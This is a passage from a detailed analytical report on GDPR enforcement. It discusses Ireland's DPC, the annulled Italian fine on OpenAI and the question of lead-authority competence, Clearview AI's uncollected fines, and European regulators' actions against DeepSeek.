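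As with the Slovak fines, much of the gap comes from which companies each authority supervises. The GDPR caps the heaviest fines at €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so an authority that supervises gyms and landlords will never approach the Irish total, however severe it is. An authority that leads cases against a few very large companies will issue few fines, because each case takes years.

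Authorities also handle complaints differently. The Spanish authority received 30,931 in 2025, according to Teiss' *Spanish data watchdog imposed €20 million in data breach fines in 2025*, and the rise in complaints led to more enforcement proceedings. The DPC settles most of its cross-border complaints, and a recent change in Irish law lets it issue a reprimand without a formal inquiry. Two authorities could therefore take the same breach equally seriously and issue very different numbers of fines. Even complaint counts are hard to compare, and the EDPB has started a project to make national authorities report their work uniformly.

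An authority can also be stricter than the law requires. For years the Dutch authority held that a purely commercial interest could never be a "legitimate interest" under the GDPR, until the Court of Justice rejected that reading in 2024. Companies in the Netherlands faced a stricter rule than companies elsewhere, but the difference was not evidence that other countries were under-enforcing the law.

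In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled the €746 million fine on Amazon that the French and Italian authorities had cited against the DPC's Instagram draft. A ranking of authorities by the value of their fines would have put Luxembourg near the top before the judgment and much lower after it, although the authority had done nothing different. An annulment can rest on procedure or on how an authority justified the amount, so this one does not by itself prove that Luxembourg was too harsh, but it deprives critics of the Irish draft of their best comparison. The EDPB's table counts fines when authorities impose them, and McCann FitzGerald notes that courts may still overturn some of them. Most of Ireland's €4 billion in fines faces the same risk.

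### What the DPC says in its defense

Helen Dixon, who led the DPC during the Meta inquiry, gave her explanation at a May 2026 conference, reported in the Law Society of Ireland's *GDPR not useful for systemic issues* (2026). She said that because the GDPR left much of the procedure to national law, the early cross-border cases produced disputes "at every single step". Companies and complainants contested even basic legal labels, including which office was the main establishment, in "almost every big case". She also objected to the volume and variety of complaints, which include neighbors quarreling over security cameras and employees using data law to fight their employers. Because the GDPR sets no priorities, she said, an authority ends up handling complaints in the order they arrive.

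The procedural argument is well supported. Litigants did contest each step, and the Irish courts were still settling the form of an appeal at the end of 2025. An authority that skips a hearing may have its decision overturned in court. The argument about priorities is weaker. The GDPR requires an authority to investigate a complaint only "to the extent appropriate". The DPC quotes these words in its annual report and describes its approach there as risk-based. It could have given a complaint affecting hundreds of millions of users priority over one about a golf club, and whether it moved enough staff to the large cases was partly its own choice.

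Resources limited that choice. Dale Sunderland, one of the current commissioners, told IAPP that about 45% of the staff handle complaints, not counting those on large-scale enforcement. That is roughly 130 of the DPC's 295 employees. The DPC's budget rose by about €1 million in 2025, or less than 4%, while new cases rose by 45%. Sunderland worries that the EU's new procedural regulation could draw still more staff away from inquiries that the DPC starts on its own initiative. The regulation will normally limit investigations to 15 months, less than a fifth of the time the Tinder inquiry took, but the limit will not apply to inquiries already under way.

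The DPC also argues that it prevents infringements by talking to companies before they launch a product. It recorded 352 such contacts with technology companies in 2025 and says it initiated 200 of them. Changes that companies make before launch don't appear in a table of fines, so this work may achieve more than the statistics suggest. But outsiders can't check how much a company conceded in a private meeting, and critics who distrust the DPC will see the contacts as a sign that it is too close to the industry.

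### Why the companies are in Ireland

Ireland attracted foreign companies long before the GDPR. It taxed corporate profits at 12.5% for two decades, and the largest groups now pay 15%. It is also the largest EU country where most people speak English as their first language. Once several American technology firms had offices in Dublin, others could hire their former employees. Tax involves much larger sums than data protection. In 2024 the Court of Justice upheld an order that Apple repay Ireland €13 billion in tax advantages. That is about three times the total fines the DPC had imposed by the end of 2025, and several hundred times the amount it had collected.

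The chronology also counts against leniency as the main reason companies came to Dublin. *El papel de la Data Protection Commission de Irlanda* (Leyva Ferzuli and Celeste, 2025) describes the DPC's predecessor, created in 1988, as having wide investigative powers but a small budget and few means to punish. It relied on amicable settlements. The arrival of large technology companies drew attention to the office, but it gained the power to impose heavy fines and the role of lead authority for the whole Union only with the GDPR in 2018. Companies that came earlier, such as Meta, may still have liked having a quiet regulator, since forum shopping was also possible under the 1995 directive.

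Companies' behavior since 2018 is harder to interpret. Meta, Google and TikTok have stayed in Ireland despite fines in the hundreds of millions. Perhaps tax and the cost of moving outweigh the fines, or perhaps fines that remain unpaid for years have little effect. Amazon's case fits poorly with the theory that companies seek out lenient regulators. It put its European headquarters in Luxembourg, also known for attractive tax arrangements, and in 2021 received a larger fine there than any the DPC had imposed.

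The figures on complaints, inquiries and fines cannot show how much an authority's strictness affects where companies settle. Measuring that effect would require a comparison group, such as drug makers, which also come to Ireland for its tax rate and workforce but have less to gain than a social network from a slow data protection authority. If companies that depend on personal data had moved to Ireland at a higher rate after May 2018 while drug makers had not, that would be evidence of forum selection. Measuring the effect on compliance would require a similar comparison, such as checking whether companies in the same line of business ask users for consent differently depending on which authority leads their cases.

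### A former Meta lobbyist as commissioner

Irish law lets the government appoint up to three commissioners to lead the DPC, each for four to five years. In October 2025 Niamh Sweeney became the third. She had earlier worked on public policy for Facebook and WhatsApp, and noyb and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected to her appointment. Zenner and Koomen cite the appointment as an example of how hard it is to secure full independence when powerful interests are at stake.

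The objection to Sweeney's past job at Meta is serious because Meta and its services account for at least €1.8 billion of the DPC's fines, Meta is still fighting the DPC in court, and other authorities have to rely on the DPC's investigations when they judge its drafts. The GDPR does not exclude people because of a former job. It requires commissioners to have relevant experience, resist outside influence, and avoid incompatible work while in office. Sweeney is also one of three commissioners, and someone who knows how a large platform prepares for a regulator may ask better questions than a career official. Staying out of Meta cases would avoid the conflict, but it would leave two people to decide the most important part of the DPC's work.

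There is little evidence yet on whether the appointment has changed anything. In the month Sweeney took office, the DPC sent Meta a preliminary draft decision on a user's request for data from 2018, which Meta then challenged in the High Court. But much of the work on that draft must have been done before she arrived. The fines on Google and Tinder in 2026 did not involve Meta.

Concerns about the DPC's independence extend beyond any one person because the Irish government appoints the commissioners, sets the DPC's budget, and has an interest in keeping the companies the DPC supervises. Zenner and Koomen report that Ireland has resisted plans for a central regulator to protect its position as host to most of the American platforms. But they describe the same problem in Brussels, where the Commission allegedly tried to install one of its own officials as European Data Protection Supervisor.

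## OpenAI's move to Ireland and the annulled Italian fine

Meta already ran its European services from Dublin when the DPC opened its inquiries, but OpenAI had no office in the EU when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It gained a lead authority only fourteen and a half months later, while several national authorities were investigating it. Italy then fined the company €15 million for conduct from before it had a lead authority, and a court in Rome annulled the fine because the case belonged in Ireland. On that reasoning, a company's choice of location can determine which authority may punish its past conduct, as well as which will supervise it in future.

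Because OpenAI had no EU office, it had to answer to each national authority separately, but it disputed when that duty began. It had released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" with an English-only interface, and it argued that the GDPR started to apply once Europeans had discovered the chatbot and used it as a service. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, rejected this argument in the decision that imposed the fine (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*, 2024). It reasoned that whether the law applies depends on what a company intends to offer, and that a free online service open to Europeans showed that intention from the first day. OpenAI and its lawyers had begun work on its GDPR paperwork six weeks after the launch.

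### The breach, the ban and the changes to ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of payment cards for 1.2% of the paying users active during a nine-hour window, including 440 people in Italy.

The GDPR gives a company 72 hours to report a breach that may put people at risk. OpenAI reported this one on 23 March, but only to the DPC. It later explained that it had been about to set up an Irish subsidiary and had assumed that the DPC would pass the information on. It set up the subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland, the day after the report. The Garante held that because OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, it should have reported the breach to every authority whose residents were affected.

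On 30 March the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. Because OpenAI had no lead authority, the Garante could use its ordinary powers and did not need the urgent procedure that Norway used against Meta later that year. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend its ban if OpenAI met nine conditions. By 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the first seven, with these main changes:

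- It published an explanation of how it trains its models on personal data and linked to its privacy policy from the home, login and sign-up pages.
- It gave Europeans an online form for objecting to the use of their data and requesting deletion.
- It named legitimate interests as its legal basis for training, because the Garante had ruled out relying on a contract with users.
- It asked new users for their date of birth, refused accounts to children under 13, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that a parent had agreed.

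Some of these measures built on earlier practice. Since ChatGPT's launch, users had been able to keep their conversations out of training by writing to OpenAI's support staff, and since February 2023 they could also use an online form. OpenAI confirmed at a hearing in April 2024 that non-users whose data it had collected from the web had no such option until the Garante intervened. It also told the Garante that the new measures had become a permanent part of its operations.

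The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI made these changes because a regulator forced it to, rather than because of a fine. The dates support this, since OpenAI made most of the changes within a month of the ban and more than eighteen months before the fine. The age check was the weakest change because a child can enter a false date of birth. OpenAI later hired a verification company, Yoti, to check ages by selfie, identity document or credit card, but only for users in Italy.

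The ninth condition required OpenAI to run an information campaign in the Italian media, whose content the Garante had to agree in advance. OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and bought advertising space in two newspapers without this agreement. The Garante objected and later treated this as a separate infringement.

### Charges, recognition and fine

The Garante continued its investigation after suspending the ban. OpenAI answered a second set of questions in November 2023, and on 26 January 2024 the Garante sent the company formal charges about its conduct up to 30 March 2023.

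Twenty days later, on 15 February, OpenAI received the DPC's formal recognition of OpenAI Ireland as its establishment in the EU. The Irish company was almost eleven months old by then, although some accounts say that OpenAI founded it that month. In February, OpenAI Ireland became the provider of ChatGPT to users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland and took on responsibility for their data.

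On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for five infringements. OpenAI had failed to report the breach to the Garante, had launched ChatGPT without first identifying a legal basis for training on personal data, had told people too little about that training, had no system for checking users' ages, and had not run the campaign as ordered. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online.

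OpenAI challenged the decision in court. In March 2025 the judge suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). OpenAI therefore did not have to pay before the Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026.

### Whether OpenAI Ireland had to make the decisions

Two days before OpenAI received the DPC's recognition, the EDPB adopted Opinion 04/2024, which confirmed that an EU office is a company's main establishment only if it makes the decisions about personal data and can carry them out. The EDPB relied partly on the law's drafting history. The European Commission's original proposal would have given a company a main establishment even if it made none of these decisions in the Union, but negotiators dropped that part.

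A company can support its claim with documents such as its records of data processing or its privacy policy. The national authorities then share their conclusions and can take any disagreement to the EDPB.

This test could have been demanding for OpenAI, because its head office was in California and a young subsidiary would have had to show that it made the decisions about Europeans' data itself. But the Court of Rome did not apply the test, because it classified OpenAI Ireland as the company's *single* establishment in the EU, and the opinion does not cover single establishments. Under the GDPR, the question for these is whether the processing takes place in the context of the office's activities, and an office counts as an establishment if it has real activity through stable arrangements. The court accepted the DPC's recognition as enough.

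A company with one European subsidiary may therefore obtain a lead authority more easily than a company with two, which is hard to justify. The EDPB's rationale for the lead authority's role is that it is close to the office that can change how the company uses data. If a company's only office cannot make those changes, its lead authority lacks this advantage, and having only one office does not make up for it.

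### When a case changes hands

The GDPR does not specify what happens to a case if a company opens, moves or closes its EU office during an investigation. In April 2019 the French and Swedish authorities asked the EDPB when an authority's competence becomes fixed. They suggested several possible moments, including the arrival of a complaint, the first contact with the company, the start of the formal decision-making procedure and the decision itself.

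The EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019) chose the final decision as the cutoff for transferring a case. Until an authority reaches one, "every pending proceeding" moves to the authority of the country where the company has established itself. The first authority's work remains valid, and the new lead authority can use its evidence. If the EDPB had chosen the start of the decision-making procedure, the Garante could have kept the OpenAI case, because it sent its charges twenty days before OpenAI's Irish establishment was recognized.

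The EDPB gave two practical reasons for the late cut-off. A lead authority can enforce its decision more easily against a company with an office in its own country, and a final decision is easy to identify, so two authorities are less likely to claim the same case or to leave it to each other. The first reason mattered little in Rome, because OpenAI had lodged a guarantee for the whole fine.

The EDPB also saw the risk of abuse, which it called "forum hopping", and said that a new establishment must be real and lasting. A company can still open a genuine office that ends an awkward case elsewhere, and a slower authority gives it more time to do so. The Garante did not reach a decision in the 322 days between its ban and the Irish recognition. The CNIL had taken 241 days to investigate and fine Google.

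### Finished and continuing infringements

The Garante knew that the DPC had become the lead authority, and it handed over part of the case. It kept the rest because of a distinction in Opinion 8/2019, which states that the questions it answers "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature". A continuing infringement is one act or omission that lasts for some time. A continuous one consists of several similar acts over a period, such as a series of unlawful marketing emails.

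From this the Garante concluded that the duty to transfer a case applies only to infringements still under way when the new establishment takes effect. Infringements that had ended before 15 February 2024 stayed with the authority that was competent when they happened. For example, the Garante considered the failure to report the breach complete on 23 March 2023, when the 72-hour deadline passed, so nothing OpenAI Ireland did a year later could continue it.

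The legal basis for training was harder to divide. The Garante treated OpenAI's failure to identify a basis before the launch as a completed infringement and fined the company for it. It left the DPC to decide whether legitimate interests can justify the training, which it regarded as part of a continuing infringement. The January 2024 charges also included ChatGPT's false statements about people, which OpenAI had argued were a matter for the DPC. That charge is not among the infringements behind the fine, so it was probably in the file sent to Dublin.

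At the April 2024 hearing, OpenAI asked for leniency partly because the infringements had lasted only from November 2022 to March 2023. This fits the Garante's view that the infringements were over, although a company may argue for a lower penalty without accepting an authority's view of its own powers.

### The court's reasons

The Court of Rome upheld the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of challenge and did not examine the other nine, so it never considered whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. It accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its case in January 2024, but held that the Garante should have sent the whole file to the DPC in February and continued as a concerned authority.

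The court treated Opinion 8/2019 as authoritative guidance on a point the GDPR does not cover, although the opinion is not legislation. It rejected the Garante's reading, which limited the EDPB's rule to continuing infringements, because the EDPB wrote that the questions "mainly" concern such infringements. In the court's view, the EDPB meant only that a change of establishment is more likely to occur during a long infringement than a short one. The same rule applies when a pending case concerns an infringement that has already ended.

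The court also worried about the consequences of the distinction. An authority must know whether it is competent before it examines a case, but under the Garante's approach it would first have to decide what kind of infringement it was dealing with, and lawyers often disagree about whether an infringement has ended. One launch could also leave two authorities with overlapping cases, as happened here.

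The Garante had argued that the law in force at the time of an infringement should govern it. The court replied that only the facts, not the law, had changed between 2022 and 2024. It also noted that other authorities had sent their files on the same conduct to Ireland, and found that the case met none of the exceptions that let another authority act when there is a lead authority.

The court's best point is that splitting a case could lead two authorities to inconsistent conclusions about the legal basis for training ChatGPT, one about 2022 and the other about later years. But every rule on competence depends on some facts. Even to identify a cross-border case, an authority must judge whether the processing substantially affects people in more than one country, which can also be disputed.

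The argument from "mainly" is weaker. The Garante plainly overstated the opinion when it read the word as "only". But the EDPB explained that it focused on long infringements because an infringement must last some time for a change of establishment to "intervene". This suggests it had in mind a company that moves while the infringement is still going on. In 2024 the EDPB's ChatGPT task force repeated the point in a footnote to its preliminary report, saying that authorities should transfer pending cases about infringements "of a continuing or continuous nature". The Court of Rome did not discuss that footnote.

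The court also cited two rulings of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, to argue that the Garante's power to fine depends on there being a company or stable organization in Italy. This argument goes too far. Read literally, it would prevent the Garante from ever fining a company with no Italian office, which contradicts the court's own view that the Garante had lawfully opened the case against OpenAI.

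### Google in 2019 and TikTok in 2021

Two earlier cases also depended on a move to Ireland. Google's European headquarters had been in Dublin for years when the CNIL imposed its €50 million Android fine in January 2019. The CNIL could still act alone because it found the Irish company had no power to decide how Google used data when people set up Android phones. Google had already announced that its Irish company would take responsibility for European users' data from 22 January, one day after the fine. France's highest administrative court upheld the decision in 2020.

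The Dutch authority's position was closer to the Garante's. TikTok had no European headquarters when the authority began investigating it in 2020, but it established one in Ireland during the investigation. The authority kept the case on one infringement that had already ended, in which TikTok had given Dutch children its privacy statement only in English. It fined TikTok €750,000 for this in July 2021 and sent the rest of its findings to the DPC.

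| Case | Irish company takes over | Fine | Under the Garante's rule | Under the Court of Rome's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, France | 22 January 2019 | 21 January 2019 | Authority competent | Authority competent |
| TikTok, Netherlands | Summer 2020 | July 2021 | Authority competent | Authority not competent |
| OpenAI, Italy | 15 February 2024 | 2 November 2024 | Authority competent | Authority not competent |

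The Google fine does not support the Garante's case, because the CNIL decided before responsibility moved to Dublin. The Dutch fine against TikTok is a real precedent for distinguishing finished from continuing infringements, though one authority's practice could not bind a court in Rome. The Dutch authority also kept jurisdiction over only a narrow infringement and imposed a much smaller fine, while the Garante kept jurisdiction over five infringements that together covered much of what critics had objected to in the launch of ChatGPT.

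### Who can punish the launch of ChatGPT now?

In *Establish, Then Escape*, Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga (2026) object that the court explained how the Garante lost its competence but not how the DPC could have gained it. In their view, a lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, so it does not cover conduct that ended before the company was established there. If they are right and the judgment stands, no authority can punish that conduct. They warn that DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company with no EU office, could open one a month before an authority issued a fine and avoid every pending fine.

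The GDPR's definitions support part of this argument. A lead authority deals with "cross-border processing", which the GDPR defines as processing in the context of the activities of one or more establishments in the Union. In early 2023 OpenAI had no such establishment. The EDPB likewise holds that when a company closes its only EU office, its processing is no longer cross-border and each national authority regains full jurisdiction.

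On this reading, the one-stop-shop never covered the launch period, and the Garante was still competent for it in November 2024. The judgment would then be wrong, but the rules would leave no gap. The Garante weakened its position by describing OpenAI's processing as cross-border simply because it affected people in several countries.

Opinion 8/2019 also supports the opposite reading, since it transfers "every pending proceeding" and lets the new lead authority use the evidence already gathered. When a foreign company opens its first EU office, any pending case must concern at least some earlier conduct, and the new lead authority would have little use for the file if it could not judge any of that conduct. But the transfer also makes sense if it covers only infringements that began before the move and continued after it, so the opinion does not prove that the DPC can fine OpenAI for conduct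 that ended in 2023.

Christakis and Monga go too far when they write that Ireland had no connection to the conduct at the time. Before February 2024 the DPC had the same power in Ireland as the Garante had in Italy, so even on their argument it should at least be able to deal with the effects of the launch on people in Ireland.

The TikTok case suggests that the gap may exist in practice. In September 2023, the DPC fined TikTok €345 million for its handling of children's data, but the fine covered only the last five months of 2020, after TikTok had established itself in Ireland. The DPC chose that period and may have had other reasons for doing so, but it did not use the inquiry to punish TikTok's conduct before the move.

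OpenAI has faced no other fine for the launch period. In spring 2023 the Spanish, Polish and French authorities and several German ones were looking into ChatGPT. The Cross-Border Data Forum noted in March 2026 that none of them had published a final decision on the period from November 2022 to March 2023. The author recalled a call shortly after the Italian fine in which a representative of another authority announced that its own OpenAI decision was ready, but that decision had not appeared. The transfers to Ireland may explain much of the lack of published decisions. The DPC could show that there is no enforcement gap by issuing a decision on the launch period.

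### An appeal or a question for the Court of Justice

The Garante received the outcome on 19 March 2026 without the reasons and could not yet say whether it would appeal. The full reasons became available on 28 May, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. No appeal or reference to the Court of Justice has come to light since, though the Garante could have appealed without announcing it.

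An appeal by the Garante could succeed. GALA's *Enel vs Garante case* reports that in 2024 the Court of Rome annulled a €26.5 million fine on the energy company Enel because the Garante had missed a deadline for notifying the charges, and that the Court of Cassation then overturned the annulment. In OpenAI's case, winning an appeal would not necessarily restore the fine, because the nine grounds that the court left unexamined would still have to be decided.

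The Court of Cassation could also ask the Court of Justice how far back a lead authority's competence reaches. As a court of last instance, it must in principle refer a question of EU law whose answer is unclear. Christakis and Monga consider this one unsettled, with good reason, because the GDPR's definition of cross-border processing conflicts with Opinion 8/2019. If there is no appeal, the question will have to wait until another company moves in the middle of a case. Every such company can cite the Italian judgment, although authorities outside Italy do not have to follow it.

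### Why OpenAI chose Ireland

The move gave OpenAI one supervisor instead of thirty and led to the annulment of the fine. Nothing in the judgment or the Garante's decision shows that OpenAI went to Ireland because it expected lenient treatment, although PPC Land's headline suggests that companies achieve such results by design. Ireland's tax rate, language and pool of technology workers could explain the choice equally well.

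The dates also make it unlikely that OpenAI founded its Irish subsidiary to escape the Garante. It founded OpenAI Ireland six days before the Italian ban, and told the Garante that it had started work on the subsidiary before the breach. OpenAI's report of the breach to the DPC on 23 March shows that it already expected to deal with the Irish authority, but any company about to open its only EU office in Dublin would have expected the same.

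The recognition twenty days after the charges looks more suspicious, because OpenAI could influence when its Irish company took over European users. But the transfer had obvious commercial uses, and waiting eleven months after founding a subsidiary to give it that role is not unusual for a company that had fewer than 400 employees at the start of 2023. Internal documents about the timing might settle the question, but none are public.

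Whatever OpenAI intended, the judgment gives later companies a reason to consider when to open a European office. If it stands, a company can launch in Europe without an office, wait to see which authorities object, and then open a genuine office in the country whose authority it prefers. The cases against it would move there unless an authority had already reached a final decision.

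## Clearview AI and DeepSeek, companies with no EU establishment

OpenAI gained a single supervisor by opening an office in Dublin. Clearview AI, an American face-search company, and DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company, have stayed outside the EU. Neither has a lead authority, so any national authority may investigate and fine them. Several acted against each company within months, far faster than the DPC acted against Meta. But Clearview has ignored its EU fines, and no authority is known to have fined DeepSeek.

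### Clearview's fines

Clearview copies photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of them. A customer, usually a police force, uploads a picture of someone and receives other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages where Clearview found them. According to noyb, the company claims to hold more than 60 billion photos.

On 27 May 2021 noyb, the British group Privacy International and other campaigners complained about Clearview AI to the authorities of Austria, France, Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom (Fortune, 2021). The four EU cases had no lead authority, so each authority decided its own. Most of the dates and amounts below come from Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*, and the Dutch figures come from Fortune's *Facial recognition firm Clearview fined €30.5 million* (2024).

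| Country | Date | Measure | Amount | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 16 December 2021 | Order to stop, and to delete data within two months | None | |
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | Fine and deletion order | €20 million | Nothing |
| United Kingdom | 23 May 2022 | Fine and enforcement notice | Just over £7.5 million | Still in court |
| Greece | 13 July 2022 | Fine | €20 million | Nothing |
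| France | 20 October 2022 | Fine for ignoring the 2021 order | €20 million | Nothing |
| France | 10 May 2023 | Penalty for continued non-compliance | €5.2 million | Nothing |
| Netherlands | 3 September 2024 | Fine and ban on using Clearview | €30.5 million | Nothing |

Clearview's EU fines total €95.7 million, which most accounts round to €100 million. The Austrian authority found that Clearview had acted illegally but did not fine it. Solomon (2025), a Greek newsroom that investigated the case with Italy's IrpiMedia, found in April 2025 that the company had not paid any of the fines. Nothing since then suggests that it has.

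Italy fined Clearview within nine months of the complaints, and Greece did so within fourteen. Italy, Greece and France each imposed €20 million over the same database, so a company without a lead authority can face several large fines where a company with an EU establishment would face one.

Clearview did not challenge any of the EU decisions. After the Dutch fine, its chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, told Biometric Update that the company had no office or customers in the EU and that the decision was "unenforceable". He was wrong to treat the lack of customers as decisive, because the GDPR also covers foreign companies that monitor the behavior of people in the EU. So far, however, he has been right that the fine could not be collected.

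Clearview did go to court in the United Kingdom, which has kept its own version of the GDPR since Brexit. A tribunal held in 2023 that the Information Commissioner, the British data protection authority, had no jurisdiction over the company, and a higher tribunal partly reversed that ruling in October 2025. Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, where a three-day hearing began on 19 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company denies both that it monitors anyone and that its work "relates to" monitoring by its clients. Its fallback argument is that services to foreign police and security agencies fall outside the law.

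Privacy International, which intervened in the case, replies that only governments, not their private suppliers, can claim such an exemption. The judges will interpret both the EU and British texts, so EU authorities may cite the result, although it won't bind them. Clearview has also argued that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). If that is true, compliance would cost it far more than the fines.

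### Why nobody has collected

To collect an unpaid fine, an authority needs something to seize, such as a bank account, premises or money that a local customer owes the company. If the company has no office and no customers in Europe, an authority in Rome has nothing to seize there and has to seek help in the United States. American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' fines and penalties, and most states' laws on foreign money judgments exclude them. The GDPR requires the Commission and the national authorities to develop cooperation with countries outside the EU, but no agreement obliges the United States to collect GDPR fines.

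Even delivering the decision can be difficult. Three years after the Italian fine, Guido Scorza, a member of the Garante, said he was working with the US Federal Trade Commission to notify Clearview officially, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*. The photographs of Italians were still on the company's servers. Moving the case to an EU-level body would not make a fine easier to collect in New York.

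Two authorities in the table have tried increasing the pressure. France set a penalty of €100,000 for each day that Clearview failed to comply, then charged it €5.2 million for 52 days. Clearview sent no proof of compliance, and this penalty is also unpaid.

When Aleid Wolfsen, chairman of the Dutch data protection authority, announced the Dutch fine, he said the authority would investigate whether it could also fine Clearview's management personally. According to PPC Land, the directors must know of the violations, have the power to stop them, fail to do so and consciously accept the result. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties, and Austria has done so for some violations.

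A criminal case would let prosecutors use EU-wide procedures against individuals, who could face arrest if they traveled to Europe. It would not by itself recover any money, and managers who stay in the United States would be hard to reach. A complaint is only a request to prosecutors, and no charges are known to have followed.

### DeepSeek and the Italian block

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, after the company released its R1 model. On 28 January the Garante asked DeepSeek which personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that the GDPR did not apply to it, that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, and that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores.

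The Garante found that the app was gone, but the website still worked and people who had already registered could log in. In its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), it concluded that DeepSeek was plainly offering its service to people in Italy, ordered it to stop processing their data immediately, and opened a full investigation. As in the first ChatGPT case, the Garante had no lead authority to consult.

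The order was addressed to DeepSeek's two Chinese companies, so its effect depended on their compliance. Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that they had only partly complied. The app had left the stores, but installed copies and the web version still worked. DeepSeek had withdrawn the app before the order, so the order itself may have changed little. The Cross-Border Data Forum, however, describes DeepSeek as effectively excluded from Italy, which is probably true for people trying to download the app but less so for anyone willing to use a browser.

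Other authorities soon followed. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) surveys thirteen EU countries, but the usual phrase "a dozen investigations" groups together quite different things.

| Main step in early 2025 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Ban and investigation | Italy |
| Investigation opened or announced | Belgium, Germany, Greece, Netherlands |
| Questions to the company or a technical analysis | Croatia, France, Ireland, Poland |
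| Warning to the public | Lithuania, Luxembourg |
| Complaint from a consumer group, no announced action | Portugal, Spain |

The EDPB widened its ChatGPT task force in February 2025 to coordinate such cases. The task force can share information but cannot decide a case, and the dispute procedure used to overrule the DPC on Meta requires a draft decision from a lead authority. Each authority therefore has to investigate the same service itself or rely informally on another's work.

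DeepSeek cooperated much more readily with South Korea, where it also had no office at first. At the Korean regulator's request, it suspended downloads on 15 February 2025. By 28 April it had appointed a local representative, let users opt out of having their prompts used for training, added an age check, stopped sending prompts to a company in Beijing, and returned the app to the stores. In Europe, it rewrote its privacy policy, but as of January 2026 it still offered no clear way to opt out of training.

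Christakis and Raj attribute the difference to the Korean regulator's record of harsh orders, stricter Korean rules on local representatives, and the likely importance of the Korean market to DeepSeek. The last two points are partly guesswork, since DeepSeek has not explained its choices. They also note that the company reportedly had fewer than 200 employees, so it may have been unable to respond to every regulator at once. Still, Korea obtained these changes even though DeepSeek had no office or assets there to seize, which suggests that wanting to stay in a market can lead a company to comply even without an establishment there.

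### A representative in Vienna

A company outside the EU that falls under the GDPR must normally appoint a representative, in writing, in a member state where it has users or monitors people. The main exception is for occasional, low-risk processing. The representative receives letters from authorities and from people who want to see or delete their data. Luxembourg's authority said that without one, it was "difficult, if not impossible" for DeepSeek's users to exercise their rights. Clearview never appointed a representative, although the Italian authority urged it to.

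DeepSeek's lack of an EU representative was an easy violation to prove. In February 2025 eight German state authorities opened a coordinated review of it, according to heise online's *Data protection authorities initiate proceedings against DeepSeek*. On 21 May the Greek authority ordered the company to appoint a representative. A week later DeepSeek reported that it had chosen Prighter, a Viennese firm that represents foreign companies, and the Greek authority closed that part of its inquiry.

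Christakis and Raj see the Greek order as proof that authorities get results from narrow, clear-cut demands. The order did work quickly, but hiring a representative costs little and does not require a company to change how it handles data.

The appointment did not make the Austrian authority DeepSeek's lead authority. Prighter is not an establishment of DeepSeek. It acts on the company's instructions and has no say over why or how DeepSeek uses data. Under the EDPB's guidelines on lead authorities, a representative therefore does not trigger the one-stop-shop. The EDPB also considers that a representative is not liable for the company's own infringements, so an authority cannot collect DeepSeek's fine from Prighter.

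### App stores, hosts and customers

If an authority cannot enforce the law against a company, it can turn to businesses that bring the company's product to Europeans. Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, tried this with DeepSeek in 2025. On 6 May she had asked DeepSeek to either withdraw its app from German stores, stop sending data to China or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did not comply, and Kamp decided against a fine because she could not have enforced it in China, according to The Edge Singapore (2025).

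The Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) announced that she had reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content on 27 June. She used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, which lets anyone notify a platform of illegal content and requires the platform to review the notice, but leaves the decision to the platform. Google said it did not intend to remove the app, and Apple had not answered by August, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. The app was still in both companies' German app stores in January 2026.

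Kamp's legal case was also open to challenge because it relied on the GDPR's rules for transferring data to other countries. Christakis and Raj point out that, in the EDPB's interpretation, those rules do not apply when a user sends data directly to a foreign company, as a Berliner does when typing a question to DeepSeek. They think the Garante had a stronger argument in treating storage in China as a breach of the duty to keep data secure. But Kamp also said that DeepSeek passes data to Chinese processors, and handing data to a separate company may well count as a transfer. Either way, the two platforms had a reason to hesitate before removing an app based on a non-binding notice.

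Authorities have less leverage through hosting companies here, because DeepSeek stores its users' data in China and has no European host that they could order to disconnect it. Authorities can reach companies that download DeepSeek's openly available models and run them on their own European servers, but those companies need not send any data to DeepSeek, so the main complaint against the chatbot does not apply to them.

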